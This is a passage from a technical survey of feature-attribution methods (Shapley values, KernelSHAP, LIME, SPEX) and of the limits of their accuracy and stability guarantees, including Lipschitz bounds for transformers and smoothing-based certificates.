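| x1 = 0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| x1 = 1 | 1 | 1 |

At the input (1, 1) the output is 1. Fixing feature 1 at 1 guarantees this output whatever the value of feature 2, so feature 2 is irrelevant. If missing features take the values 0 and 1 equally often, the average output is 0.75 with neither feature known, 1 with only feature 1 known and 1.25 with only feature 2 known. Learning feature 1 therefore changes the average by 0.25 if feature 2 is unknown and by −0.25 if it is known, which gives feature 1 a Shapley value of 0. Learning feature 2 changes the average by 0.5 if feature 1 is unknown and by 0 if it is known, so feature 2 gets a Shapley value of 0.25 although it is irrelevant.

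To find out how common such cases are, Marques-Silva and Huang examined all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features, at all 16 inputs. In 61.7 per cent of the functions, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one input. Across all pairs of function and input, this happened in about 10 per cent, and an irrelevant feature had the largest attribution in 0.16 per cent. These rates are for all possible functions, and the rates for trained classifiers may differ.

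The critics have answered several objections. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) concedes that the early examples treated class labels as numbers and might have been rare cases. Later examples include regression models, whose output is a number, and continuous functions with a finite Lipschitz constant. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that misranking occurs for functions with any number of yes-or-no features.

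*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) considers the objection that other definitions of Shapley values exist. In the two-feature example, some of these definitions remove the problem and others do not. With a fixed baseline of (0, 0), the Shapley values are 0.5 and 1, so the irrelevant feature still ranks first. With a baseline of (0, 1), they are −0.5 and 0, which matches the logic.

The strongest defence of Shapley values is that they measure something other than relevance. Feature 1 correctly receives a 0 because learning its value raises the expected output in one context and lowers it by the same amount in the other. The 0 is misleading only if a user takes it to mean that the feature has no influence, but people do read it that way. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect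 on survival.

The critics now accept Shapley's formula. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) traces the problem entirely to the set function. Létoffé and colleagues describe a replacement that assigns 1 to a subset of features if it guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise. In the two-feature example, feature 1 then scores 1 and feature 2 scores 0. Because these scores add up to 1 instead of to the change in output, the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues does not apply to them.

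This repair requires checking whether a subset guarantees the prediction, which is too slow for complex models. For these, the critics' tool nuSHAP checks only a sample of inputs, so any guarantee applies only to that sample. Létoffé and colleagues compared its rankings with SHAP's on 11 datasets, using an overlap score from 0 to 1 that gives more weight to the top features. The average score ranged from 0 on handwritten digits to 0.84 on a small dataset of iris flowers. They conclude that there is essentially no correlation, which fits most of the larger datasets but not the iris data. Disagreement between the tools also cannot show which ranking serves a user better.

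### Choosing the features with the highest scores

Users often select features by keeping the k with the highest attribution scores. This can miss almost all of the achievable value even when the set function is monotone and submodular, where greedy search is guaranteed at least 63 per cent of that value. *When Do Score-Based Data Valuation Methods Work, and Why?* (2026) proves this for choosing training examples. The proof uses only the set function, so it also applies to input features.

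Suppose an image has 110 regions in 11 groups of ten, and the regions within a group are perfect substitutes, like features 1 and 2 of G. One group adds 1 to the network's response if any of its regions is present, and each of the other ten groups adds 0.99 under the same condition. When regions are added in a random order, only the first region from each group changes the response, and each region in a group is equally likely to come first. Each region's Shapley value is therefore 0.1 in the strongest group and 0.099 in the others.

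The ten highest-scoring regions all belong to the same group, so selecting them gives a response of 1. Selecting one region from that group and one from each of nine others would give 9.91. With k regions to choose and k + 1 such groups of k regions each, choosing by score reaches only about 1/k of the best value, so it cannot guarantee a fixed percentage of the best value for every k. Greedy search finds the best subset here because once it picks one region from a group, the others in that group add nothing.

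A guarantee holds again under bounded curvature, which requires every element to keep at least a fixed fraction of its individual gain once all the others are present. Perfect substitutes violate this condition because they keep none of their gain. But redundancy is the only obstacle in this example, and complementary features can reverse the comparison. In G, features 3 and 4 have the two highest attributions and form the best pair, but greedy search on the response misses that pair.

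## Error bounds for sampled attributions and sparse interactions

The networks in the examples so far were small enough to compute Shapley values exactly. Running a real network on every subset of features takes far too long, so users nearly always work with estimates.

No shortcut to Shapley values works for every network. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, describe a set function that is 0 everywhere except possibly at one hidden subset. If the function is non-zero there, the subset's members have non-zero Shapley values, but an algorithm that can only run the network may have to try almost every subset to find the hidden one. Reading the weights does not help in general either. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2020) proves that exact computation for networks with sigmoid units is #P-hard, meaning at least as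 hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) proves the same for a network with one hidden layer and two-valued units, and *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) finds that the computation stays hard for neural networks even with a fixed baseline, the simplest set-up.

These results concern the worst case, and some small networks are easier. In *Verified SHAP*, Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026) compute bounds on the network's response for whole groups of subsets at once and split a group only where the bounds are loose. They obtained exact SHAP values for 25 features in about five minutes, while the standard software, which tries every subset, ran out of memory above 20. On a dataset with 60 features they bounded each value to within 10 per cent of the output, but on three smaller datasets they got no tight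 bounds.

### The regression behind KernelSHAP

Most software samples subsets instead. KernelSHAP relies on a result that Abraham Charnes and colleagues proved in 1988, which describes the Shapley values as the solution of a regression. Fit an additive model to the set function, with one coefficient per feature, and require the coefficients to add up to the full change in output. Weight the squared error at each subset of size s by

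w(s) = 1 / (C(d, s) · s · (d − s)),

where d is the number of features and C(d, s) is the number of subsets of that size. The best-fitting coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. KernelSHAP fits the same model to a random sample of subsets. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) shows that its estimates converge to the correct values as the sample grows, but convergence alone puts no limit on the error after, say, 1,000 runs.

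Musco and Witter prove such a limit for a variant called Leverage SHAP. It picks a subset size at random, with every size equally likely, then picks a random subset of that size and adds its complement to the sample. KernelSHAP picks very small and very large subsets more often than Leverage SHAP does.

1. Let R be the weighted squared error that the true Shapley values leave, summed over all subsets. R is 0 only if the set function is additive.
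2. With probability at least 1 − δ, the sampled regression finds coefficients whose error over all subsets is at most (1 + ε)R. The number of runs needed is of the order of d log(d/δ) + d/(εδ).
3. The Shapley values are the best fit, so the estimate's error is R plus the weighted squared distance between the two fitted models. That distance is therefore at most εR.
4. In this regression, the squared distance between the fitted models equals the average squared error per Shapley value. The average squared error is therefore at most εR too.

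In Musco and Witter's result, the summed squared error is at most εγ times the sum of the squared Shapley values, where γ equals R divided by the variance of the Shapley values across features. For an additive model, γ is 0. The four-input network G has R = 0.46 and a variance of 0.0625, so γ is about 7.3. For a hidden subset of 10 features out of 20, γ is about 185,000, and the bound is useless unless ε is so small that running every subset would take less computation. The theorem is therefore consistent with the hardness results.

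### What the bound is worth

The theorem applies to every network because it holds for any set function. It doesn't require monotonicity, diminishing returns or smoothness, and the only randomness it relies on is the sampling, which the user controls. Among the guarantees considered so far, only the completeness of Shapley values requires as little.

However, the bound is loose. For 100 features, ε = 0.1 and 95 per cent confidence, the proof's constants require 160,000 pairs of subsets, or 320,000 runs. If the output changes by 1 in total, the average Shapley value is 0.01. If the best additive model is also typically off by 0.3, the guarantee allows a typical error of 0.03 per feature, three times the average value.

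Measured errors are much smaller. In tests on eight datasets with only ten runs per feature, the squared error of Leverage SHAP averaged at most 1.4 per cent of the summed squares of the Shapley values. The optimised version of KernelSHAP reached 2.3 per cent on the hardest dataset. Musco and Witter ran these tests on decision trees because exact values for trees are quick to compute. Boetius and colleagues later had exact values for small neural networks, and Leverage SHAP also beat KernelSHAP on those. The code in Musco and Witter's tests differed slightly from the algorithm in their proof, because it sampled a fixed number of subsets of each size instead of a random number. They believe the guarantee still holds for this version but have not proved it.

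Sampling each subset with its complement helps more than the bound suggests. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, prove that Shapley values depend only on the odd part of the set function,

(v(S) − v(N∖S)) / 2,

where N∖S contains the features outside S. Apart from a constant, this is half the two-sided score from the section on greedy search. That score is modular for G, so an additive model fits it perfectly. Three suitable pairs, together with the baseline and the full input, give G's exact Shapley values in 8 runs instead of 16, despite its γ of 7.3. More generally, Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026), in *PolySHAP*, prove that KernelSHAP with pairs returns the same estimates as a regression that includes every pairwise interaction.

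These results all concern the distance between an estimate and the Shapley value. More runs bring the estimate closer to that value, but the Shapley value is not the same as the effect of deleting a word such as "terrible".

### What LIME's coefficients measure

LIME's linear model comes from a similar regression. For an image, LIME makes copies, randomly keeping or replacing each region. It gives more weight to copies that resemble the original, and a width parameter controls how fast the weight falls as the resemblance decreases. Damien Garreau and co-authors worked out what the fitted coefficients converge to as the number of copies grows.

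*What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) gives a formula for the limit. When the width is large, all copies count about equally, and a region's coefficient is the network's average response with the region present minus its average response with the region absent. This holds even if the network is far from linear. For G, the coefficients are 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1, the same as the Shapley values. For the network that responds only when eyes, nose and mouth are all present, each part has a coefficient of 0.25. The coefficients add up to 0.75, but the output changes by 1, so completeness fails.

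The coefficients also depend on how the image is divided into regions. If the whole face is one region, that region gets a coefficient of 1. If the face is split into ten regions and the network responds only when all ten are present, a region matters only when the other nine are present, which is true of one copy in 512. Each region then gets a coefficient of about 0.002, roughly the size of the random error from 1,000 copies, so the face no longer stands out in the explanation even though the network is the same.

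The width can change the sign of a coefficient. Suppose a feature raises the output by 1 unless two other features are both present, when it lowers the output by 1. With a large width, the coefficient is 0.5. If the width is narrow enough that the other two features are each present in 90 per cent of the weighted copies, the coefficient is 1 − 2 · 0.9² = −0.62. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) shows that such reversals occur for tabular data, calls them worrying and recommends a large width, since all the coefficients vanish when the width is very small. The default width is often so large that the weights make no difference, and LIME is then hardly local, since its coefficients describe averages over heavily altered copies.

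*An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) compared its large-width formula with runs of LIME on linear models. The formula's predictions fitted well at large widths but became doubtful at small ones.

### Writing the response as a sum of interactions

The limit formulas show what LIME computes, but not how well a linear model fits the network. For G, the best linear model explains two thirds of the variance in the response over all 16 subsets, and the rest comes from interactions. Methods such as SPEX are designed to capture these interactions as well.

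Any set function has an exact expansion into interaction terms:

f(S) = Σ F(T) · (−1)^|S∩T|,

where the sum runs over all subsets T. Each coefficient F(T) belongs to the interaction among the features in T, and the number of those features is the interaction's order. The squared coefficients, leaving out the one for the empty set, add up to the variance of the response over all subsets. In G, seven of the 16 coefficients are non-zero:

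| Interaction | Coefficient | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Empty set | 1.25 | none |
| {1} and {2} | −0.25 each | 13% together |
| {3} and {4} | −0.5 each | 53% together |
| {1, 2} | −0.25 | 7% |
| {3, 4} | 0.5 | 27% |

SPEX assumes that real networks look like this on a larger scale, with few interactions that matter (sparsity) and few features in each (low order). An input with 100 features has about 10³⁰ possible interactions, so nobody could find the important ones without some such assumption.

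*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) finds the large coefficients with a technique from digital communications. It chooses the masks so that each of 256 bins contains the sum of many coefficients. If few coefficients are large, most of them fall in a bin with no other large one. SPEX then flips predetermined groups of features in every mask. Flipping a group reverses the sign of a large coefficient if the group contains an odd number of the features in that coefficient's interaction. The pattern of signs therefore encodes which features are in the interaction, and an error-correcting code makes it possible to recover them even when smaller coefficients corrupt some of the signs.

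The proved guarantee covers only this decoding step. If one interaction dominates a bin, the code identifies it whenever its order plus the number of corrupted signs is at most t. Kang and colleagues set t = 5, so the lemma guarantees that the code identifies a single feature with up to four wrong signs and an interaction of order five with no wrong signs. It does not cover higher orders. They leave the theory of the complete algorithm to future work and warn that SPEX can fail if the response is not sparse.

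Other researchers have tried to prove that networks must have sparse interactions. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) shows that sparsity follows if the network has no interactions above some order, its average confidence is higher when fewer features are masked, and its confidence does not collapse on masked inputs. The paper argues that well-trained networks usually meet these three conditions. Users can check the second and third by averaging the network's confidence over random masks. The first is much harder to check, and it already assumes much of what users want to know.

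### How sparse language models are

The strongest evidence comes from masks that SPEX did not use for fitting. Kang and colleagues tested it on 10,000 such masks, chosen at random, for each input and measured R², the share of the variance in the network's response that the fitted terms explain. They used DistilBERT, a small language model, to judge film reviews, and Llama-3.2-3B to answer questions about a paragraph (DROP) or several Wikipedia articles (HotpotQA).

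| Task and input length | Interactions found | R² of SPEX | R² of LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 370 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Reviews, 128–255 words | 114 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 82 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 77 | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| DROP, 256–511 words | 57 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 108 | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 73 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

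For long reviews, about a hundred terms explain most of the variance, which strongly supports sparsity. For DROP, they leave around half unexplained. That could mean the response is not sparse, or that SPEX needed more runs to find the remaining terms.

The rows for the shortest inputs are not real held-out tests, because SPEX had probably seen nearly every test mask already. An input with 11 words has only 2,048 masks, and SPEX used about 16,000 runs for inputs of that size. A shortage of runs can therefore hardly explain the 13 per cent of the variance that SPEX left unexplained on the short HotpotQA inputs. A regression with every interaction up to order four explained 84 per cent of the variance on the same inputs. Interactions among five or more sentences may therefore account for up to 16 per cent, although some of that could be fitting error.

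Fumagalli and colleagues found more direct evidence against the low-order assumption. They tested a Shapley estimator that treats all interactions of order five or more as zero. Its error was about a seventh of their own method's on a tree model for cancer data, but 35 to 40 times larger than their method's on DistilBERT and an image transformer. They conclude that these high-order interactions are mostly negligible in trees but remain "highly active" in deep networks. Yet in Kang and colleagues' tests, interactions up to order four explained all the variance, to two decimal places, in DistilBERT's response to short reviews. Both findings can be true if the high-order terms are too small to show up in R² but large enough to cause errors in an estimator that treats them as zero.

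Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, add a third assumption, that important interactions are hierarchical. If three words interact strongly, then so do pairs of them. Decision trees are good at finding such patterns, so ProxySPEX fits them to the network's responses and extracts the interactions from them. It needed about a tenth as many runs of the network as SPEX for equally faithful explanations. To test the assumption, the researchers took the strongest interactions and counted how often removing one feature left another interaction on the list. It did so more than 80 per cent of the time for a review task and a captioning task. However, they identified the interactions with SPEX, so the evidence comes from a method that looks for sparse structure.

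AND and OR gates are hierarchical in this expansion, but an exclusive-or, which responds when exactly one of two features is present, is not, because neither feature has an effect on average. In simulations, Butler and colleagues found that trees do worse on sparse functions that are not hierarchical.

Several 2026 papers report sparse interactions in larger models, using terms that work like AND and OR gates. According to *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026), the strongest 3 to 5 per cent of interactions closely reproduce a language model's output on every masked version of an input. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) finds similar patterns in models such as Phi-4 and Gemma-3-12B. *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (2026) covers language models with up to 14 billion parameters.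 Testing every mask is feasible only for a small set of features, and in its vision tests this paper leaves the rest of the image unmasked. It also chooses the terms with an objective that encourages sparsity. A short list of terms is therefore partly a product of the method, but a close match on every mask is still evidence that the list describes the model's response to those masks.

### What held-out masks can test

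Held-out error can be estimated without any assumption about the network. If a surrogate predicts the response well on 10,000 fresh random masks, it will predict well on average for other masks drawn the same way. A user can run this test on the input that needs explaining, whereas no such test is possible for diminishing returns.

The guarantee covers only masks "drawn in the same way". When each of 100 words has an even chance of being kept, a mask usually keeps between 40 and 60 of them, and the chance that it keeps 90 or more is below one in 10¹⁶. Yet users mostly ask about the original input and what would happen if a word or two changed. Suppose a network adds 1 to its output only when all 100 words are present. A surrogate without this term would be wrong by 1 on the original input, and the random masks would almost certainly never reveal the error.

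Drawing the test masks by size, as Leverage SHAP does, would help because about 100 of 10,000 masks would then lack exactly one word. Kang and colleagues also masked the features that the surrogate ranked as most influential and measured how much the network's output changed. SPEX outperformed single-feature methods on long inputs. The test checks the surrogate's ranking against the network itself, but only for the removals they tried.

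The choice of masks also affects which method looks best. SHAP's estimates had an R² of −17 for the longest reviews, far worse than always predicting the average. Kang and colleagues find this unsurprising because Shapley values are designed to add up to the output, not to predict the response to random masks.

Even a complete set of masks covers only masked versions of the input. A surrogate fitted to a review can predict the network's output when a placeholder replaces "terrible", but it has no term for replacing "terrible" with "superb" or for rephrasing the sentence. Testing those cases requires running the network on them.

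Kang and colleagues did this in one case. They gave Llama-3.2-3B a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model answered correctly in only 11.8 per cent of 1,000 attempts. SPEX assigned negative values to many words in an irrelevant final sentence about the reader not having stretched. When the researchers deleted that sentence, accuracy rose to 20.8 per cent.

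## Stability guarantees and the smoothness they require

A surrogate can match the network on almost every random mask and still miss a small change that overturns the result. Stability guarantees concern such changes and are unrelated to the sensitivity axiom.

Stability can refer to the explanation or to the prediction. Suppose an explanation of a chest X-ray highlights a patch of the left lung. If faint noise in the scan moves the highlight to the right lung, the explanation is unstable. If the network predicts pneumonia from the highlighted patch alone but a healthy lung when a strip of the shoulder is added, the prediction is unstable under added features. Guarantees against either problem require some limit on how fast a function can change.

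### Attacks on saliency maps

A saliency map shows an attribution as an image. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017) constructed pairs of images that look identical and get the same label but have very different saliency maps. It did this for maps computed with the slope at the input, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients. The paper warns that a doctor might use such a map to decide where to take a biopsy.

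Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, chose the new map in advance. They altered an image x in small steps to minimise

‖h(x′) − t‖² + γ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²,

where x′ is the altered image, h its saliency map, t the target map and g the network's output. After a few thousand steps, a photograph of a dog had the saliency map of a cat. They attacked six explanation methods on the image classifier VGG-16, with 100 images for each. No image changed class, and the outputs typically moved by about 0.001.

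Integrated gradients can change sharply between two nearby inputs. For example, a network can compute min(x1, x2) as x1 − ReLU(x1 − x2). With a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients give all the credit to the smaller feature. The credit therefore moves from feature 1 to feature 2 between (1, 1.01) and (1.01, 1), although the output is 1 at both.

Dombrowski and colleagues explain the effect through the surface of all inputs that share the same output. The slope vector is perpendicular to this surface, so it turns quickly wherever the surface bends sharply. For min(x1, x2) the surface is an L-shaped line, and the slope vector turns by 90 degrees at the corner. ReLU networks have many such corners. To round them off, one can replace ReLU(u) with softplus, ln(1 + exp(βu))/β, which approaches ReLU as β grows. For a softplus network, and two nearby inputs p and q with the same output, they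 prove that

‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ |λ| · d(p, q) ≤ βC · d(p, q).

Here n is the slope vector scaled to length 1, λ is the strongest curvature of the surface nearby, and C depends on the weights. The proof follows the shortest path from p to q along the surface. The curvature limits how fast the slope vector can turn along this path. The theorem also assumes that the slope never gets too close to 0.

For a ReLU network, β is infinite, so the bound rules out nothing. Even for a softplus network, d is the distance along the surface, which can be large even when two images differ by only a few faint pixels.

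Dombrowski and colleagues therefore recommend computing the explanation on a softplus copy of the network, with β around 1. This largely restored the original maps of manipulated images, and the smoothed maps were harder to attack, even by attacks that targeted them directly. But these maps explain the copy rather than the original network. With β = 1, the copy of min(x1, x2) splits the slope almost equally between the two features at both inputs, which is stable and arguably fairer, but it outputs 0.31 at both, where the original outputs 1.

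### Certificates for the explanation

Averaging a saliency map over noisy copies of the input limits how much the map can change between nearby inputs, for any network. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the distributions of noisy copies for two inputs at distance d overlap except for a share of at most about 0.4d/σ. If every score in the original map lies between 0 and 1, a pixel's average score can therefore change by at most about that amount, however erratic the original map is.

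*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses smoothing of this kind to certify individual pixels. It reduces the attribution map to a yes or no for each pixel, then certifies that a pixel's value stays the same under any sufficiently small change to the image. This works with any attribution method. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) also smooths the explanation. For a deep network, it adds a conformal step, which measures how much explanations change on a sample of cases and sets a limit that new cases of the same kind will rarely exceed. That limit covers typical cases and loosens under the stress conditions in the paper's tests.

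These certificates are useful only for small changes. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers. Changing each by 0.01, which is barely visible, moves the image a distance of 3.9. With σ = 0.1, the averaging bound then allows a score to change by up to 15, although scores only range from 0 to 1. Sarpong and Commey still list certified attributions as an open research direction in 2026.

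### From a Lipschitz constant to a safe radius

For predictions, the usual stability bound takes two lines to derive. Suppose that no class probability can change by more than L times the size of a change in the input, so that L is a bound on the Lipschitz constant. A change of size r then lowers the leading class by at most Lr and raises the runner-up by at most Lr. The label therefore cannot change while r is below

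(leading probability − second probability) / (2L).

If the two probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2 and L is 0.1, the label cannot change within a radius of 3. The radius can be a distance between pixel values or a number of added features, as long as L uses the same measure.

Fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLUs have a finite Lipschitz constant. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) explains that each layer can stretch a change in its input by at most a fixed factor, and that the product of these factors is an upper bound on the network's constant. Computing the exact constant is NP-hard, so researchers rely on upper bounds like this one.

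The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants can be far larger than the network's true constant. Suppose one layer multiplies feature 1 by 10 and feature 2 by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but each layer has a constant of 10, so the bound is 100. With ten such pairs in a row, the true constant is still 1, but the bound is 10²⁰.

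### Attention has no global constant

Transformers don't even have a finite Lipschitz constant if their inputs are unbounded. Kim and colleagues proved this for standard dot-product attention. In the simplest case, each of N positions holds a single number xᵢ. Attention replaces xᵢ with a weighted average of all the numbers, where the weight on xⱼ is proportional to exp(a · xᵢ · xⱼ) for some learned a.

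1. Set xᵢ to 0. Every weight is then 1/N, and the output at position i is the plain average.
2. Differentiate this output with respect to xᵢ. The slope is a · Var + 1/N, where Var is the variance of the N numbers.
3. Spread the other numbers further apart. The variance grows without limit, and so does the slope.

With a = 1 and the numbers 0, 10 and −10, the slope at the first position is 67. Raising the 0 to 0.1 moves the output there from 0 to 5.8. With the numbers 0, 100 and −100 instead, the slope is 6,667.

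This result matters less in practice. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) points out that real inputs come from a finite set and are therefore bounded, which restores a finite constant. But that constant depends on the range of the inputs, and certification needs a small constant.

Two reviews, *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) and *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), report that the Lipschitz bounds for attention grow with sequence length and vector size. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues, 2025) gives the formulas for two earlier bounds. For a single head, 1,000 positions with vectors of length 1, and weight matrices of norm 1, the older formula gives about 2 billion, while the later one, which grows only with the square root of the sequence length, gives 122. If the vectors have length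 10, the later formula gives about 11,000.

Yudin and colleagues' own bound depends on where the head attends, through a factor that measures how easily the attention weights shift. This factor reaches its maximum of 0.5 when two positions share all the attention equally. It is at most 0.02 when one position gets 99 per cent, and 0.001 when 1,000 positions get equal shares. On photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection, their estimate of this factor in the image transformer ViT-L was 3.5 per cent too high on average. Two older estimates were 85 and 2,019 per cent too high. They report a tighter bound for the attention operation as a whole, but a bound for the full network still has to combine dozens of these operations.

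### A finite constant that rules nothing out

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) show in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* how large the combined bound becomes. They rescaled attention, removed the normalisation layers and capped the weights throughout training, so that every model had a known finite bound. Their largest models had 145 million parameters and predicted the next token (a word or part of a word) in internet text.

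| Model | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | none | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| Tightly capped weights | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| Loosely capped weights | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 160 |

A bound of 10²⁶⁴ is finite, so the theorem applies. But even if the leading token were 10 logits ahead of the next, the certified radius would be below 10⁻²⁶⁰. The smallest positive number in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the certificate covers no change to the input that this arithmetic can represent.

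The real network is probably much smoother than this bound implies. Its activations, the numbers that pass between layers, stayed below about 160 on a batch of 393,000 tokens, which Newhouse and colleagues take as a sign that it operates far from the worst case. The bound multiplies the worst cases of all the layers together, although there may be no single input that triggers them all.

Small networks do better. A transformer with a bound below 2 predicted characters in Shakespeare with 60 per cent accuracy. Its loss was lower than a standard model's, though Newhouse and colleagues caution that the standard model may not have been well tuned. They also compared two simple image classifiers, each about 45 per cent accurate, with bounds of 15.2 and 7,619. Under deliberate attack, the accuracy of the classifier with the smaller bound fell more slowly.

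Redesigning attention can also give it a global Lipschitz constant. Kim and colleagues base the weights on the distance between vectors instead of their product, which works only if two of the weight matrices are equal. According to *LipsFormer* (2023), that restriction makes models less accurate, so its model uses the angle between vectors instead. When Newhouse and colleagues trained a LipsFormer on their internet text, the bound on its constant was 10¹³⁰ and its accuracy was 30.1 per cent.

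### Smoothing a model by hiding features at random

Xue, Alur and Wong (2023), in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, build a new model whose Lipschitz constant they know in advance, rather than trying to bound the original network's. They want the prediction to remain stable when the network is given more features than the explanation shows. In their opening example, SHAP selects a quarter of a photograph, and an image transformer classifies that quarter as a goldfish but predicts an axolotl when one more patch is added.

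An explanation is stable if adding features to it never changes the label. If it shows 16 of 64 patches, there are 2⁴⁸ possible additions, or about 281 trillion, which is too many to check. The guarantee is therefore limited to additions of up to r patches, where r is called the radius.

Their smoothed model hides features at random and averages the original network's outputs:

1. Choose a probability λ, such as 1/4.
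2. Keep each feature of the input with probability λ and set the others to zero.
3. Run the network on the result, and average its class probabilities over all such random masks.

Suppose a user adds one patch to the explanation. The network's output can change only when the random mask keeps that patch, which happens with probability λ. The output lies between 0 and 1, so its average over masks changes by at most λ. Adding r patches changes the average by at most λr. The smoothed model has a Lipschitz constant of at most λ with respect to the number of added patches, and the certified radius is the gap between the top two probabilities divided by 2λ.

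This proof assumes only that the network's outputs are probabilities, so it holds for transformers and for networks with jumps. Each feature must have probability λ of being kept by the random mask, but the features don't have to be masked independently. Xue and colleagues therefore design a set of just 64 masks, so 64 runs compute the average exactly and the certificate has no sampling error.

The certified radii are small. The gap between two probabilities is at most 1, so the radius is at most 1/(2λ), or one patch for λ = 1/2, two for λ = 1/4 and four for λ = 1/8. When Xue and colleagues searched for additions that changed the label, they often found none until they had added up to half of the patches. The search can miss such additions, so the true radius lies between the certified radius and the search's estimate.

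A larger radius requires a smaller λ, so the network receives less of each input. Xue and colleagues fine-tuned their networks on masked inputs for each λ, but accuracy still fell as λ shrank. ResNet50, a convolutional image classifier, lost the most accuracy. The image transformer and the small language model RoBERTa lost less, which Xue and colleagues attribute to transformers being more tolerant of missing features.

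### The certificate covers the smoothed model

The certificate applies only to the smoothed model, not to the original network. A hospital that wants to use the certificate must also make its diagnoses with the smoothed model, which can rely on the input differently than the original does.

The four-input network G shows how differently. As before, its set function splits into contributions from single features and from pairs. Random masking keeps a pair of features with probability λ², so it shrinks the contribution of a pair more than that of a single feature. Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, prove the general rule, that a contribution from a group of k features shrinks by a factor of λᵏ. With λ = 1/2, G changes as follows:

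| | G | Smoothed G |
|---|---|---|
| Output with all features | 3 | 1.25 |
| Shapley value of feature 1 or 2 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Shapley value of feature 3 or 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Fall when feature 1 is removed | 0 | 0.25 |

In the review example, "not" and "good" matter more than "terrible" to the original network but less to the smoothed one. Each set of attributions is correct for its own model. Besides reducing accuracy, the smoothing that provides stability suppresses the interactions that made the original network hard to explain.

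### Soft stability

Jin and colleagues return to the original network and seek a weaker guarantee. They define the stability rate at radius r as the probability that the prediction stays the same when up to r features are added at random, with every such addition equally likely. In an example from *soft stability*, on the website of their research group, DebugML, LIME and SHAP highlight similar parts of the same image, but at a radius of 2, LIME's selection has a stability rate of 0.37 and SHAP's has 0.76.

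Estimating the rate is simple. The algorithm draws N random additions, runs the network on each, and counts how often the label stays the same. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent trials, the estimate is within ε of the true rate with probability at least 1 − δ if

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

This gives 150 runs for an error of 0.1 at 90 per cent confidence, and about 15,000 for an error of 0.01. The number of runs doesn't depend on the size of the network or the number of features. The theorem assumes only that the draws are independent, which the user controls.

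Jin and colleagues also offer a test for what they call hard stability, meaning that no addition changes the label. If 22 random additions all preserve the label, a user can be 90 per cent confident that at most 10 per cent of additions would change it. With the 150 random additions that they used, that 10 per cent limit drops to 1.5 per cent. Like random checks of diminishing returns, the test cannot rule out rare exceptions.

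A comparison of the sampling method with multiplicative smoothing used 2,000 ImageNet photographs, each cut into 196 patches, and 10,653 tweets. Each explanation showed the top quarter of the features. The older certificates from multiplicative smoothing end at a radius of 1/(2λ), while the sampled rates remained informative well beyond that. On tweets, the older certificates were competitive at small radii, but only with heavy smoothing (λ = 1/8). For images, LIME and SHAP had higher stability rates than gradient-based methods, and all of them had higher rates than randomly chosen patches. For RoBERTa, the differences between methods were smaller.

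Sampling does better in the comparison partly because the two certificates guarantee different things. Multiplicative smoothing covers every addition within its radius, but for an altered model, while sampling covers most additions for the original model.

A high stability rate also doesn't prove that an explanation is good. A classifier that always predicts "healthy" has a rate of 1 for any selection of features. The rate also compares each prediction with the one for the highlighted features alone, so if those features produce the wrong label, it measures how often the network repeats that label. A user should first check that the highlighted features reproduce the original prediction.

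### Does mild smoothing help?

Jin and colleagues also tried smoothing with λ of 0.5 or more, which is too mild for useful certificates of the older kind. This smoothing generally raised the stability rate with little loss of accuracy. The increase was largest for the convolutional networks ResNet18 and ResNet50, and larger for RoBERTa than for the image transformer.

Their theoretical explanation is weaker than these measurements. They state that if the original network's stability rate is at least 1 − Q/γ, the smoothed model's rate is at least 1 − λQ/γ, where Q adds up the contributions of groups of hidden features and γ is the distance to the decision boundary. But Q leaves out groups that mix hidden features with highlighted ones. If an explanation highlights "not" and hides "good", and the network responds only to the two together, then Q is 0 and the theorem gives a stability rate of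 1, even though adding "good" changes the output. Including the mixed groups in Q corrects this error and keeps the factor of λ.

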